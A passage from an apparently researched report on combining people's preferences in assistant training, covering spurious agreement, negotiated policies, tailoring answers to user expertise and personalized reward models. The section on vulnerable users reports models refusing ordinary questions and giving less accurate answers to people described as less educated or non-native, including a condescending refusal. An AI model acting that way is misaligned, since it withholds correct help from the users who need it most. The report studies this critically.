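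Danan and colleagues call this agreement spurious because the fishing industry would object if it expected two degrees of warming. Yet the agreement appears to pass the no-betting test, since both industries would want the device if they both expected four. Passing the test is weak support for the device, because a belief that would justify everyone's choice need not be true, or even likely. If the sea warms by only two degrees, the fishing industry will have lost part of its catch for nothing.

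Shared beliefs may not be enough either if they are vague. Suppose both industries think that any rise between two and four degrees is possible, and both judge each option by its worst case. The fishing industry will want the device as insurance. Danan and colleagues point out that the industry would no longer want it if a treaty let it fish in a neighbour's safer waters, so the agreement depends on what other protection the industry has. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) also find spurious agreement among people who consider the same range of beliefs plausible, and they trace a new impossibility result to it.

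### When each person knows half the answer

Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, raise a different objection to these repairs. In their example, someone draws a card from a shuffled pack that contains one joker. Alice and Bob can bet together that it is an ordinary card or that it is the joker, and will split any winnings equally. Alice then learns privately that the card isn't black, and Bob that it isn't red. The table shows Alice's and Bob's beliefs, using the paper's rounded numbers.

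| Belief | Red | Joker | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, at first | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Alice, after her clue | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Bob, after his clue | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Average of Alice and Bob | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

Both are 96 per cent sure that the card is ordinary, so both want to bet that it is. They have the same values and agree on the only probability that matters to the bet, so Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's condition requires the group to bet. But the card is neither black nor red, so it must be the joker, and the bet is certain to lose. Averaging their beliefs still gives the joker a probability of only 4 per cent.

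Mongin and Pivato call this complementary ignorance, because each person lacks exactly what the other knows. The repair based on shared values doesn't rule out the example, since Alice and Bob have the same values. The no-betting test doesn't rule it out either, because the belief they both started with would justify the bet.

A defender could say that these conditions apply only to people's initial beliefs, before anyone has private information. Mongin and Pivato answer that what counts as initial is partly a matter of convention, and that the beliefs relevant to real decisions typically reflect information people already have. Raters surely have such information. Before they see their first comparison, a pharmacist and a parent have each learned things about medicines that the other hasn't.

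Mongin and Pivato's solution applies unanimity only to a source of uncertainty on which everyone shares the same probabilities, and lets the group form its other beliefs separately. They acknowledge that this avoids the wrong answer about the card but doesn't supply the right one. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, defend the separation. They treat what a group should believe as a question about knowledge and how it should weigh its members' interests as a question of ethics, and see no reason why one theorem should answer both. For instance, it would be odd to settle the maximum dose of ibuprofen by the same method as the balance between comfort and risk.

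Pivato and Tchouante add that a planner who knew Alice's and Bob's full beliefs could work out that only the joker is left, because Alice gives black a probability of zero and Bob gives red a probability of zero. A developer who sees only that both chose the same bet could not work this out. Conversation may also help. In a similar example with balls drawn from an urn, Mongin shows that two people who make the same mistake will correct it as soon as they hear each other's judgements. Raters who work alone don't get this chance, and most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one rater.

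### One policy for parties with different beliefs

The repairs so far give up part of the Pareto principle. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) instead keeps it in full and lets the group's priorities change. In its setting, two parties, such as two countries or a couple buying a household robot, must negotiate a machine's policy before it starts work. They want a Pareto optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other, when each judges by their own beliefs.

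*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with a cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If their robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy before they see the cake.

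A robot that gives Alice and Bob fixed weights cannot deliver this. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds of the total, the robot always splits the cake. If her weight is higher, she always gets all of it, and if it is lower, Bob does. (At exactly one third or two thirds, the robot is indifferent between two of these choices, but still cannot give both people an expected 27.) Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy must instead choose, at every step, the action that maximises

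w₁ × L₁ × E₁ + w₂ × L₂ × E₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights. E₁ is the value the first party would expect from the action, given what the machine has observed so far, and L₁ is the probability of those observations under the first party's original beliefs. E₂ and L₂ are defined the same way for the second party.

With equal starting weights, a red cake makes Alice's weight nine times Bob's, because she gave red a probability of 0.9 and he gave it 0.1. Leaving out the common starting weight, giving her the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20. After three independent events, each with an outcome to which Alice had given a probability of 0.9 and Bob 0.1, her weight would be 729 times his. If they had the same beliefs, L₁ and L₂ would always be equal and the weights would never shift, as in Harsanyi's original theorem.

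In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) develop the result further for decisions made in sequence. They also built a simple agent of this kind and studied its behavior in a simple environment.

This approach treats spurious agreement as a chance to make a deal. The cake policy resembles the duel because, under any single belief about the colour, the policy has a total expected value of 30, compared with 40 for splitting the cake. A machine that gave both men equal weight and could only hold or cancel the duel would hold it, since both expect to gain. Critch and Russell want to make sharing a machine attractive enough that rivals don't race to build their own, and that depends on what each party expects when it signs.

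Even as an account of what parties would sign, the result depends on the strong assumption that each party knows what the other believes and still doesn't change its mind. Critch and Russell call this assumption critical and suggest that future work should help parties share information before they settle on a policy. They also note that the parties must remain willing to honour the agreement after its implicit bets are settled, which may be hard for Bob if the cake turns out to be red.

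The shifting weights would be much harder to defend in an assistant for the public. A pharmacist will usually predict the course of a fever better than a parent, so the assistant would gradually give the parent's interests less weight. The pharmacist's record is a good reason to trust the pharmacist's beliefs about medicine, but it doesn't justify caring less about the parent's child. Critch and Russell suggest office software that a team controls jointly. The team's members could at least negotiate the terms, whereas the users of a public assistant have not agreed to any such bet.

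### Two raters who like the same answer

An invented case shows how spurious agreement could affect an assistant's training. A pharmacist and a parent compare two answers to the question about ibuprofen and paracetamol. One is a short, confident yes, provided the doses stay within the limits on each packet. The other gives the same advice with more explanation and several qualifications. Both raters choose the short answer. The pharmacist prefers it because she can check it at a glance and needs nothing more. The parent cannot check it, but chooses it because its confidence makes it seem true.

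The comparison records only that both raters chose the short answer, not what would have changed their minds. If the short answer had been wrong, the pharmacist would have rejected it and the parent would still have chosen it. Unlike the duellists, the pharmacist and the parent both want a correct answer, but they disagree about whether confidence is evidence of correctness. Dandekar and colleagues showed that beliefs can change raters' choices, but here different beliefs lead to the same choice, so the result doesn't reveal them.

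The pharmacists and parents both chose the short answer, which is correct, so their agreement does no harm in this comparison. It can cause problems when the reward model scores new answers. The chosen answer was both correct and confident, so the comparison alone does not show which quality to reward. Suppose the two groups later compare a confident answer that gives the wrong dose with a cautious one that gives the right dose. If the pharmacists again judge by correctness and the parents by confidence, the parents will choose the wrong answer, and it will win if they outnumber the pharmacists.

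The split vote at least warns the developer that the raters judge by different standards, and a developer who never collects such a pair would miss that warning. Keeping only the comparisons on which different types of rater agree, as Shirali and colleagues do to find the average preference, would make this problem worse, because it would keep the pair where the confident answer was right and discard the one where it was wrong.

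## Adapting to the user within one model

In the medicine example, pooled training gave users an average value of 0.55 when everyone could have had 1. Most of the loss came from not knowing who was asking, so the most promising reply to the argument about average preferences is for the assistant to find out. A policy's input includes the conversation so far and any stored notes about the user, so one model can give the pharmacist and the parent different answers. Tailoring here means giving different responses to the same request based on what the assistant knows or infers about the user.

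Step 3 of the argument remains true even if the assistant tailors its answers, because a policy still treats users alike when it cannot tell them apart. But the step matters much less if the assistant can usually tell them apart. The strength of this reply therefore depends on how often the assistant judges users' expertise correctly, and on what happens to the users it misjudges.

### Guessing, compromising or asking

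In the example, the plain answer is worth 1 to a novice and 0 to an expert, the technical answer is worth 0 to a novice and 1 to an expert, and the middle answer is worth 0.6 to both. Suppose the assistant tailors its answer to the type of user it thinks it has, and is right with probability q. Tailoring is then worth q on average, because a misjudged user gets 0, so it beats the middle answer only when q is above 0.6. If one group makes up more than 60 per cent of users, tailoring also has to beat giving everyone that group's favourite. With 70 per cent novices, giving everyone the plain answer is worth 0.7 on average, so q must be above 0.7.

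The assistant could instead ask, "Are you a health professional?" If users reply honestly, everyone gets their best answer, so asking is worth 1 − c, where c is the penalty for asking the question. When the two groups are about equal in size, the best choice is as follows.

| Accuracy of the guess | Cost of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| q above 0.6 | less than 1 − q | Ask |
| q above 0.6 | more than 1 − q | Tailor without asking |
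| q below 0.6 | less than 0.4 | Ask |
| q below 0.6 | more than 0.4 | Give the middle answer |

An assistant that guesses correctly 80 per cent of the time should ask a question only if asking is less than a fifth as bad for the user as a wrong guess. A parent worried about a dose will probably not mind one question, but someone who wants the boiling point of water would find it absurd.

The assistant can vary its approach from one request to another. Suppose it can guess the type of half its users with 95 per cent accuracy from how they write, but the type of the other half with only 55 per cent accuracy. Tailoring for everyone is worth 0.75. Tailoring for the first half and giving the second half the middle answer is worth 0.775. If asking a question reduces the value of an answer by 0.1, tailoring for the first half and asking the second half is worth 0.925, compared with 0.9 for asking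 everyone. This works only if the assistant can tell which of its guesses are reliable.

The two kinds of mistake are probably not equally bad. Palta and colleagues found that users were often satisfied with answers above their level but not with answers below it. If the technical answer were worth 0.5 to a novice instead of 0, the assistant should give it whenever the chance that the user is an expert is above one third, and give the plain answer otherwise. The middle answer would never be the best choice. But a parent who misunderstands a technical answer about doses could do harm, which would be a reason to raise the threshold.

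### How a model learns to adapt

A policy that can adapt to its user may not do so unless training rewards it. Raters can teach an assistant to give technical answers to technical questions, but when a pharmacist and a parent send the same question, raters can't tell who is asking, so the reward model can't learn to score answers differently for each.

Developers can supply the missing information through the assistant's instructions. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) describes a system that gives a model different instructions for each level of user. Novices get detailed, step-by-step explanations without advanced jargon, and experts get deeper knowledge in fewer words. Intermediate users get a balance of the two, which is much like the middle answer but goes only to people it is likely to suit.

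Another option is to make the training standards depend on the user. *ClinAlign* (2026) sets out principles for medical answers that distinguish laypeople from professionals, whom it identifies by their training or terminology. Its tasks include questions about whether medicines interact. Under such principles, the pharmacist's preferred answer could score well when the request appears to come from a pharmacist and badly when it appears to come from a parent.

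It is less clear which facts about a person an assistant should use. *ReLay* (2026) cites research in which tailored health information often worked better than generic information, but it calls which characteristics to use an open question. One review it cites found up to nine categories, including demographics, preferences and psychological factors, but little understanding of how to change the message to match them. Expertise would be the wrong characteristic for the sceptic, who may know just as much about ibuprofen as the parent.

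### Estimating expertise from one question

In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) ran one of the most direct tests of tailoring to expertise. They recruited 40 students from chemistry, computer science and business. Each student used a chatbot for 25 minutes on each of three tasks, one from each field, so everyone spent most of the time outside their own subject. Before sending each question, students rated their expertise on it from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). Of the 1,270 questions, students rated themselves novices on 651 and experts on only 45.

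The system first uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to estimate the user's expertise from the wording of the question and the rhythm of the typing. For each word, GPT-4.1 receives figures on how long the user held down the keys, the gaps between keystrokes, the typing speed and the number of deletions, on the assumption that people type familiar terms more fluently. It also receives ten other questions from the same person, with that person's own ratings. A model then answers the question after receiving instructions that describe what users at the estimated level need.

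The estimates missed the students' own ratings by 0.398 points on average, compared with 1.162 for the best earlier method that Park and colleagues tested. That comparison overstates the improvement, because more than half of the questions came from novices, and labelling every question "novice" would have given an average error of 0.947, which is better than the earlier method.

Much of the system's accuracy also came from the examples from the same person. With only those examples and the wording, the error was 0.488, so typing rhythm added fairly little. The system did worse when the examples came from other people, as they would for a new user. It was also weakest on experts, with an F1 score of 0.43, compared with 0.86 for novices. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

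The researchers showed students two answers to each question, one tailored and one not, without saying which was which. Students rated their satisfaction with the tailored answers at 4.36 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.71 for the others. But the tailoring used the students' own ratings of their expertise, so the result doesn't show that tailoring works when the system has to infer expertise.

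A follow-up tested this by having sixteen of the students rate three new answers from a newer model, GPT-5.3, to their old questions.

| Self-rated expertise | Questions | No tailoring | Inferred expertise | Self-reported expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 291 | 3.60 | 4.02 | 4.08 |
| Beginner | 72 | 3.49 | 3.96 | 4.15 |
| Intermediate | 90 | 3.66 | 3.83 | 3.67 |
| Proficient | 44 | 3.57 | 3.91 | 3.89 |
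| Expert | 25 | 3.52 | 4.12 | 4.28 |
| All | 522 | 3.59 | 3.98 | 4.01 |

Overall, students were about as satisfied with answers tailored to their inferred expertise as with answers tailored to their self-reported expertise, and the small difference was not significant. Tailoring to self-reported expertise raised satisfaction by 0.48 for novices and 0.76 for experts, but by only 0.01 for intermediates. A tentative explanation is that the untailored answer was a compromise that already suited intermediates. However, they rated it only slightly higher than everyone else did, and the expert figures come from only 25 questions.

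The study measured satisfaction, which may not reflect learning. Students took a quiz at the end of the first study, but they had all seen both kinds of answer, so their marks cannot show which kind taught them more. The model that wrote the tailored answers was also given extra advice on how to explain things, and the researchers did not test answers deliberately written for the wrong level, so some of the gain may come from the advice rather than from matching the student's level. Still, the gain appeared with two models, and the students didn't know which answers were tailored.

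### One person at several levels

The students' expertise varied widely from question to question, even within a subject. Some raised their ratings as they learned during a session, and others lowered them when they met an unfamiliar concept. A fixed description of a person predicts this changing expertise poorly. When Park and colleagues had a model estimate expertise from the question and a profile that included age, field of study and use of AI, the average error was 1.251, again worse than calling everyone a novice.

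An assistant that remembers its users can misjudge their expertise on a particular request. A note that someone is a pharmacist could mislead it when they ask about tax, or even about medicines for a dog. The assistant needs to estimate the user's expertise for each request, using their job title as only one piece of evidence.

### When people want a question

Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, studied when an assistant should act on what it knows about a user and when it should check. Their work concerns tastes, not expertise. In one example, a user says she prefers savoury food and later mentions exploring local bakeries, so the assistant can't be sure the old preference still holds.

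The researchers showed people 500 conversations and asked which response they preferred. When the user had stated a preference and nothing contradicted it, 90.4 per cent of choices favoured simply acting on it. When the evidence was unclear, only 8.5 per cent did, while 55.4 per cent favoured asking for information or checking the old preference, and 26.6 per cent favoured offering options without committing to any.

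These choices fit the simple model above. People wanted a tailored answer when the assistant had good evidence about the user. Otherwise, most wanted it to ask a question, though a sizeable minority preferred something like the middle answer. However, the participants were judging someone else's conversation, so they may have underestimated how annoying it can be to answer questions.

Dey and colleagues then tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that when the evidence was unclear, 59 per cent of their responses still acted mainly on the old preference. Given four options, two of them suitable, the models picked a suitable one 82.4 per cent of the time, but they wrote one themselves only 36.9 per cent of the time. They nearly always succeeded when the researchers told them which approach to take, so their difficulty was deciding to ask. General instructions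 and examples did not reliably fix this, but training on people's choices helped. The conversations were synthetic and other models judged the responses, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real use.

An assistant also has to ask the right question. *Vision* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), a proposal about home assistants that reports no experiment, distinguishes between knowing too little about a person and knowing that the person's wishes vary. In the first case, it helps to ask what the person usually wants. In the second, the assistant should ask about the present situation or stop trying to find one fixed preference. A pharmacist who sometimes wants a quick check and sometimes a full list of exceptions can't usefully answer "Do you like technical answers?", but can easily answer "Is this for a patient or for someone at home?"

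The proposal would also let users correct the assistant's assumptions about them and limit how often it asks questions. For many requests, it would be quicker to answer first and ask afterwards. The assistant could say yes and give the doses, then offer the exceptions or an explanation of how the drugs work. The parent would get the urgent part immediately, and the pharmacist would lose only a few seconds.

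### How well models change level

Whether the assistant guesses or asks, it has to write an answer at the right level. Early models were bad at this. In *Know Your Audience*, Rooein, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) asked four models to answer 100 science questions for readers of different ages and education levels. Only about 15 per cent of answers fell within the recommended range of reading difficulty. On a scale where higher scores mean easier text, ChatGPT's answers averaged 17.3 for 11-year-olds and 17.5 for readers aged 22 to 23. But the scale measures only the length of words and sentences. A separate program could reliably tell answers for children from answers for adults, so the models were changing something the scale didn't measure.

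Models in 2026 still had trouble adjusting the complexity of their answers. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) describes a chat interface that lets readers adjust the complexity directly, so the model doesn't have to guess what they need. But when the researchers asked five models for several versions of answers to scientific questions, the changes in complexity were often inconsistent. Most models could make a simple answer more complex, but at the higher levels their changes went in the right direction not much more often than chance. A pharmacist who asks for more technical detail might therefore get a different answer that is no more technical.

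Some evidence suggests that assistants already adjust to their users without being told to. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, analysed a million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in November 2025. Claude estimated how many years of education a person would need to understand each side of a conversation. The averages for the two sides had a correlation of 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across US states, out of a maximum of 1. The researchers conclude that Claude can give sophisticated answers but tends to do so only when the user's prompt is sophisticated.

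These correlations are weaker evidence about individual users than they seem. Averages for whole countries hide the differences between conversations, and the subject of a conversation affects the education level of both the prompt and the answer. Requests about software required 13.8 years of education for each, while requests about everyday life required 9.1 years for the prompt and 9.4 for the answer. A country whose users ask more about software would score higher on both measures even if Claude ignored how they wrote. The same model also rated both prompts and answers. The figures are consistent with tailoring, but they can't show whether a pharmacist and a parent who want to know the same thing get different answers.

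Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, came closer by varying how people asked while keeping what they wanted roughly the same. They took real requests for writing help, mostly for drafting, summarising, translating and editing, and had a model translate Chinese originals into English of varying quality. They gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download. When a request was poorly organised or used a limited vocabulary, the response tended to have the same weaknesses, though the models did not copy spelling mistakes.

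Giving worse responses to requests in weaker English is an unhelpful kind of adaptation. Someone who asks for help with an email because their English is limited wants a better email than they could have written alone. On a four-point scale, each one-point improvement in an aspect of the request's English raised the overall quality of the response by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5. The difference between the lowest and highest level on one aspect would then be 0.12 to 0.42 points, which is modest but affects people who are already at a disadvantage. Part of the difference may come from lost information, since the translations did not preserve the meaning perfectly.

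### Users who are easy to misjudge

An assistant that matches its answers to the level of the user's wording will underestimate experts who write briefly. A pharmacist might well type "Can I combine ibuprofen and paracetamol?" between customers. The assistant can just as easily overestimate a parent who copies the term "NSAID" from a leaflet without knowing that it refers to a group of drugs that includes ibuprofen.

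Park and colleagues give real examples of GPT-4.1 misjudging a student's expertise from wording alone and from typing alone. One student, a self-rated expert, asked the chatbot to "tell me everything that you know" about two methods of scheduling in operating systems. From the wording alone, GPT-4.1 classified this as a novice's request for an overview. With the typing data, it correctly identified an expert who typed the technical terms without hesitation. Another student, a beginner in chemistry, asked about infrared and Raman activity. From typing alone, GPT-4.1 rated this student as proficient, although the wording showed that the student was asking for a basic explanation.

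Such mistakes may fall mostly on one group. Suppose that 80 per cent of users are novices, and that the assistant correctly identifies 90 per cent of novices but only 50 per cent of experts. Its overall accuracy is 82 per cent, well above the 60 per cent needed to beat the middle answer. Yet experts get an average value of 0.5, less than the 0.6 they would get from the middle answer. This is still much better than the zero they would get if everyone received the plain answer, which has the highest mean value of any single answer here. A developer should therefore check accuracy for each group separately.

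### Worse answers for people who seem less educated

In the cases described so far, a misjudged user gets a true answer at the wrong level. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, found that some users were also more likely to get a false answer or no answer. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the person asking. They used 817 questions that tested common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams.

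On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate when the biography described someone with less education or a non-native speaker of English. On the science questions, the differences were smaller and not always significant. Claude also refused to answer almost 11 per cent of the time for less educated, non-native speakers, compared with 3.6 per cent when there was no biography. In one refusal, it wrote that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It answered the same questions correctly for other people.

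Tailoring cannot justify this, because a less educated person may need a different explanation, but the correct option in a multiple-choice test is the same for everyone. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that pooled training may be part of the cause. Raters with little expertise may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, so a model could learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem uneducated. They did not test this, and biases in the pretraining text could have the same effect.

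These models are now old, and language models wrote most of the biographies, which may be caricatures. Few people introduce themselves this way before asking a question, although an assistant with a memory may hold similar information. Later studies have looked at subtler signals. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) added the same yes-or-no advice question to conversations with different kinds of user, and found that the answers depended on how the user wrote. But in *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), a study of race and nationality, two small open-weight models refused more often when users stated that they were Black, and almost never when users wrote in a dialect. A penalty for stating an identity therefore doesn't always extend to people whose writing only hints at it.

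The quality of answers can evidently depend on who seems to be asking, but it is unclear how much education affects it in current assistants. Developers could find out by repeating Poole-Dayan and colleagues' test with real conversations. If accuracy falls for some users, estimating their expertise better would not help, and might make the problem worse by identifying more of the people who get less accurate answers.

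### What the assistant has to know about you

Tailoring also reduces users' privacy. Typing rhythm is an extreme case because it differs so much between people that it can help identify them. When Park and colleagues had all the students type the same paragraph, every timing measure differed significantly between individuals. They also warn that typing may reflect tiredness, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment, any of which could make an expert look like a novice. The extra data reduced the average error only from 0.488 to 0.398.

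Users can decline to answer a question about their job, but they can't hide their wording from an assistant they write to. Rooein and colleagues cite earlier research that identified the education level of social media users from their writing with high accuracy. The assistant might infer that the parent left school early or that the sceptic distrusts doctors, without either of them knowing.

Asking people about their expertise is more transparent than inferring it, and in the follow-up both methods produced the same satisfaction. Self-ratings also seem reasonably informative. In the chemistry task, students who called themselves novices averaged 5.1 out of 9 on the quiz, and those who called themselves proficient or expert averaged 7.3. People may overstate their expertise when they have something to gain, and rating every question would soon become tedious. But a button marked "more technical"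 would spare most users the effort and would collect much less data about them than recording every keystroke.

A user's expertise varies from one question to the next, so an assistant could also discard its estimate after each answer. This would protect users' privacy and stop old assumptions from affecting new questions. But the most accurate estimates relied on ten other questions from the same person, so an assistant that keeps no record of its users will misjudge them more often and have to ask them more questions.

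## Training methods that keep disagreement

To tailor answers well, an assistant needs a reward that scores the same answer differently for a pharmacist and a parent. Pooled training cannot produce such a reward because it doesn't account for who made each choice. Several newer methods keep that information or try to infer it from patterns in people's choices. Most of them describe each person or group once and apply that description to every request. This works better for lasting tastes, such as a dislike of bullet points, than for expertise, which varies by subject.

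### A few weights for each person

Barreto and colleagues assume that everyone judges answers by the same qualities but gives those qualities different weights. They call the qualities reward features, and score response y to request x for person h as

r_h(x, y) = w_h1 × φ₁(x, y) + … + w_hd × φ_d(x, y)

Each φ measures one quality of the response and is the same for everybody. Each w records how much person h likes or dislikes that quality.

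Suppose answers have two features, ease of reading and technical detail. The plain answer about ibuprofen and paracetamol scores 1 and 0, the technical answer 0 and 1, and the middle answer 0.6 on both. A parent with weights of 3 and 0 gives the plain, middle and technical answers rewards of 3, 1.8 and 0. A pharmacist with weights of 0 and 3 gives them 0, 1.8 and 3. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the pharmacist will choose the technical answer over the middle one 77 per cent of the time and over the plain one 95 per cent.

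In practice nobody names the features or states their weights. The method learns both from comparisons:

1. The developer attaches a number to each comparison to show which rater made it. The number need not identify the person.
2. Training adjusts the features and every rater's weights together, until the formula predicts the raters' choices as well as possible.
3. A new user ranks some pairs of answers. The features now stay fixed, so the developer has to fit only that user's weights, which is a simple and reliable calculation.
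4. The assistant uses the personal reward to choose its answers, for example by writing several and giving the user the one with the highest score.

Barreto and colleagues tested this on simulated people, each of whom liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The model adapted well to a new user after about 30 ranked pairs. With ten, it predicted around 70 per cent of the user's other choices, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten, did no better than chance.

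The researchers also adapted only the last layer of an ordinary pooled reward model to each user. This did no better than the unadapted model, which suggests that the model had not learned the features on which people differed during pooled training. A developer who wants rewards personalized to each user therefore needs to record who made each choice from the start.

The raters' preferences also have to vary enough to reveal the features that later users care about. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, used a similar combination of shared features and personal weights, and their guarantees assume that the raters' weights vary along every dimension. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) examines when data from varied users can identify the shared features. If no rater knows enough about medicines to notice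 that an answer lacks a warning about kidney disease, training is unlikely to produce a feature for such warnings. Without that feature, a pharmacist who joins later has no weight that can express a preference for them.

Each person's weights also stay the same for every request, so the pharmacist's preference for technical detail would carry over to questions about tax. The formula allows features that depend on the request, so training could produce a separate feature for "technical detail in an answer about medicines". But each person would then need a weight for every subject, and would have to rank pairs of answers in each subject.

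### A written summary of each person

A written description of a user can hold more information than a few weights can. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) presents PLUS, a method in which one model writes a short summary of what a user seems to want, based on the user's past conversations. A reward model then takes the summary as input along with each answer it scores.

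Training alternates between the two models. The reward model learns to predict users' choices from the current summaries. The summariser then learns by reinforcement, and receives a higher reward when its summary makes the reward model assign a higher probability to the user's actual choice. In one test, half of the simulated users wanted to hear about cats and half about dogs. An untrained summariser wrote that one user liked short, factual information, while the trained one reported an interest in cats. PLUS predicted 99.8 per cent of choices in this test, while a pooled reward model did no better than chance.

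PLUS improved less on the pooled model with real users than with simulated ones. When simulated users cared about either helpfulness or honesty, PLUS predicted 69.4 per cent of their choices and the pooled model 58.1 per cent. On new conversations with about 1,000 real participants in PRISM, the figures were 62.9 and 59.8 per cent, and PLUS did poorly on participants it had not seen in training. When Nam and colleagues gave the summaries to GPT-4o, its answers beat its usual ones 72 per cent of the time, but a reward model that had read the participants' survey answers chose the winners instead of the participants.

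In principle, PLUS is better suited to expertise than fixed weights are. A summary could describe the user as a pharmacist who wants exceptions in answers about medicines and plain language in answers about tax. Nam and colleagues also suggest letting the user read and correct the summary. They did not test whether the summaries capture expertise.

### Tests on real people's choices

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence against personal rewards in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They split each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part, so that they could remove the personal part and see what it contributed. They used the choices of 1,029 people in PRISM and 200 people in Community Alignment, a five-country dataset. The typical person in their Community Alignment sample had made 225 comparisons.

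The personal weights did not measurably improve predictions. In Community Alignment, the full model predicted about 67 per cent of new choices, and removing the personal weights changed this by less than 0.1 percentage points. In both datasets, a person's own weights predicted their choices about as well as those of somebody picked at random. For people new to the model, adapting to five of their comparisons made predictions 1.2 percentage points less accurate, and adapting to more was never more accurate than using the shared weights alone.

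Eldagla and colleagues tested whether the method could find personal preferences at all by planting artificial ones in the PRISM data. Accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent, so the method can find a strong signal in this amount of data. They also retested LoRe, which has the same structure as reward features. It fitted 99.5 per cent of the choices it had trained on in Community Alignment but predicted only 61 per cent of new ones, so it had largely memorised the training choices. LoRe's creators had published better figures, but told Eldagla and colleagues that a bug in the data preparation had affected those figures.

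These results make it doubtful that people have strong, stable preferences that apply to everything they ask, but they are much weaker evidence about the effect of expertise. If a pharmacist prefers technical answers about medicines and plain ones about tax, a single set of weights averages the two and may show no preference. A fairer test would group the comparisons by how much the person knew about each request, but Eldagla and colleagues did not sort their data this way.

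Personal preferences have also been hard to predict in other tests. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, stayed below 76 per cent accuracy in every domain. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports a correlation of only about 0.3 between reward models' scores for personalised answers and human ratings. The raters also agreed only moderately with one another, so part of the problem may be that they were asked to judge what would suit somebody else.

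Learning one user's tastes from a limited number of choices can apparently weaken a reward model's general ability to recognise good answers. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. Where users strongly disagreed, the gap between the best and worst methods reached 36 per cent. Personalisation also lowered scores on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20 per cent. The models were small and old, and the size of the loss may differ in current ones.

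### Finding hidden groups

If individuals make too few comparisons to learn from, a developer can look for groups of people who choose alike. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) does this by combining direct preference optimisation with expectation–maximisation, a standard statistical method for sorting data into unlabelled groups.

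The developer decides how many types to look for and makes that many copies of the starting model. Training then repeats two steps. In the first, it estimates how likely each rater is to belong to each type:

P(rater is type k) = s_k × L_k / (s₁L₁ + … + s_K L_K)

Here s_k is the current estimate of type k's share of raters, and L_k is the probability that model k assigns to all of the rater's choices together. In the second step, each model trains on every rater's choices but gives more weight to raters who probably belong to its type.

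Suppose there are two models and the two types of rater are equally common. A rater makes three choices, and the first model gives each choice a probability of 0.8, while the second gives each 0.4. Then L is 0.512 for the first model and 0.064 for the second, so the rater has an 89 per cent probability of belonging to the first type. The first model will learn mostly from raters like this one, so the next round of sorting will separate the two types more clearly.

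This method was tested on simulated raters from four countries, modeled on opinion polls. It predicted choices more accurately than ordinary training for two countries and less accurately for the other two, but separated preferred from rejected answers by a wider margin in all four. The benefit for a real assistant would also depend on matching each new user to the right model, which again takes several comparisons or a question.

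L_k multiplies together all of a rater's choices, which is a weakness when a rater's expertise varies by subject. A pharmacist who rates answers about both medicines and tax will look like a mixture of two types. Sorting raters separately for each subject would solve this, but would leave fewer choices for sorting each rater.

### Why three options reveal more than two

Chidambaram and colleagues prove that if each rater compares only one pair of answers, it may be impossible to tell what types of rater exist, even with unlimited raters. Suppose half of the raters are experts who prefer more technical answers, and half are novices with exactly the opposite preference. The experts' votes for one answer balance the novices' votes for the other, so every pair splits 50 to 50. Raters who saw no difference between the answers would produce the same data.

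Suppose each rater picks the best of three answers: a plain one, a technical one and one exactly halfway between. Raters who saw no difference would choose each answer a third of the time. But if the experts and novices choose fairly reliably (b = 10), the plain and technical answers each get just under half of the votes and the halfway answer gets 0.7 per cent, which makes the split in the population obvious. More generally, having each rater choose once among three or more answers is enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, if rewards are a weighted sum of known features and the answers vary enough.

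The result also requires that a rater's type does not affect which requests and answers the rater sees. InstructGPT's raters broke this condition when they skipped requests that called for expertise they lacked. Choices about difficult medical questions then come mainly from people who think they understand the questions, so the data may hide the difference between experts and novices that the method is meant to find.

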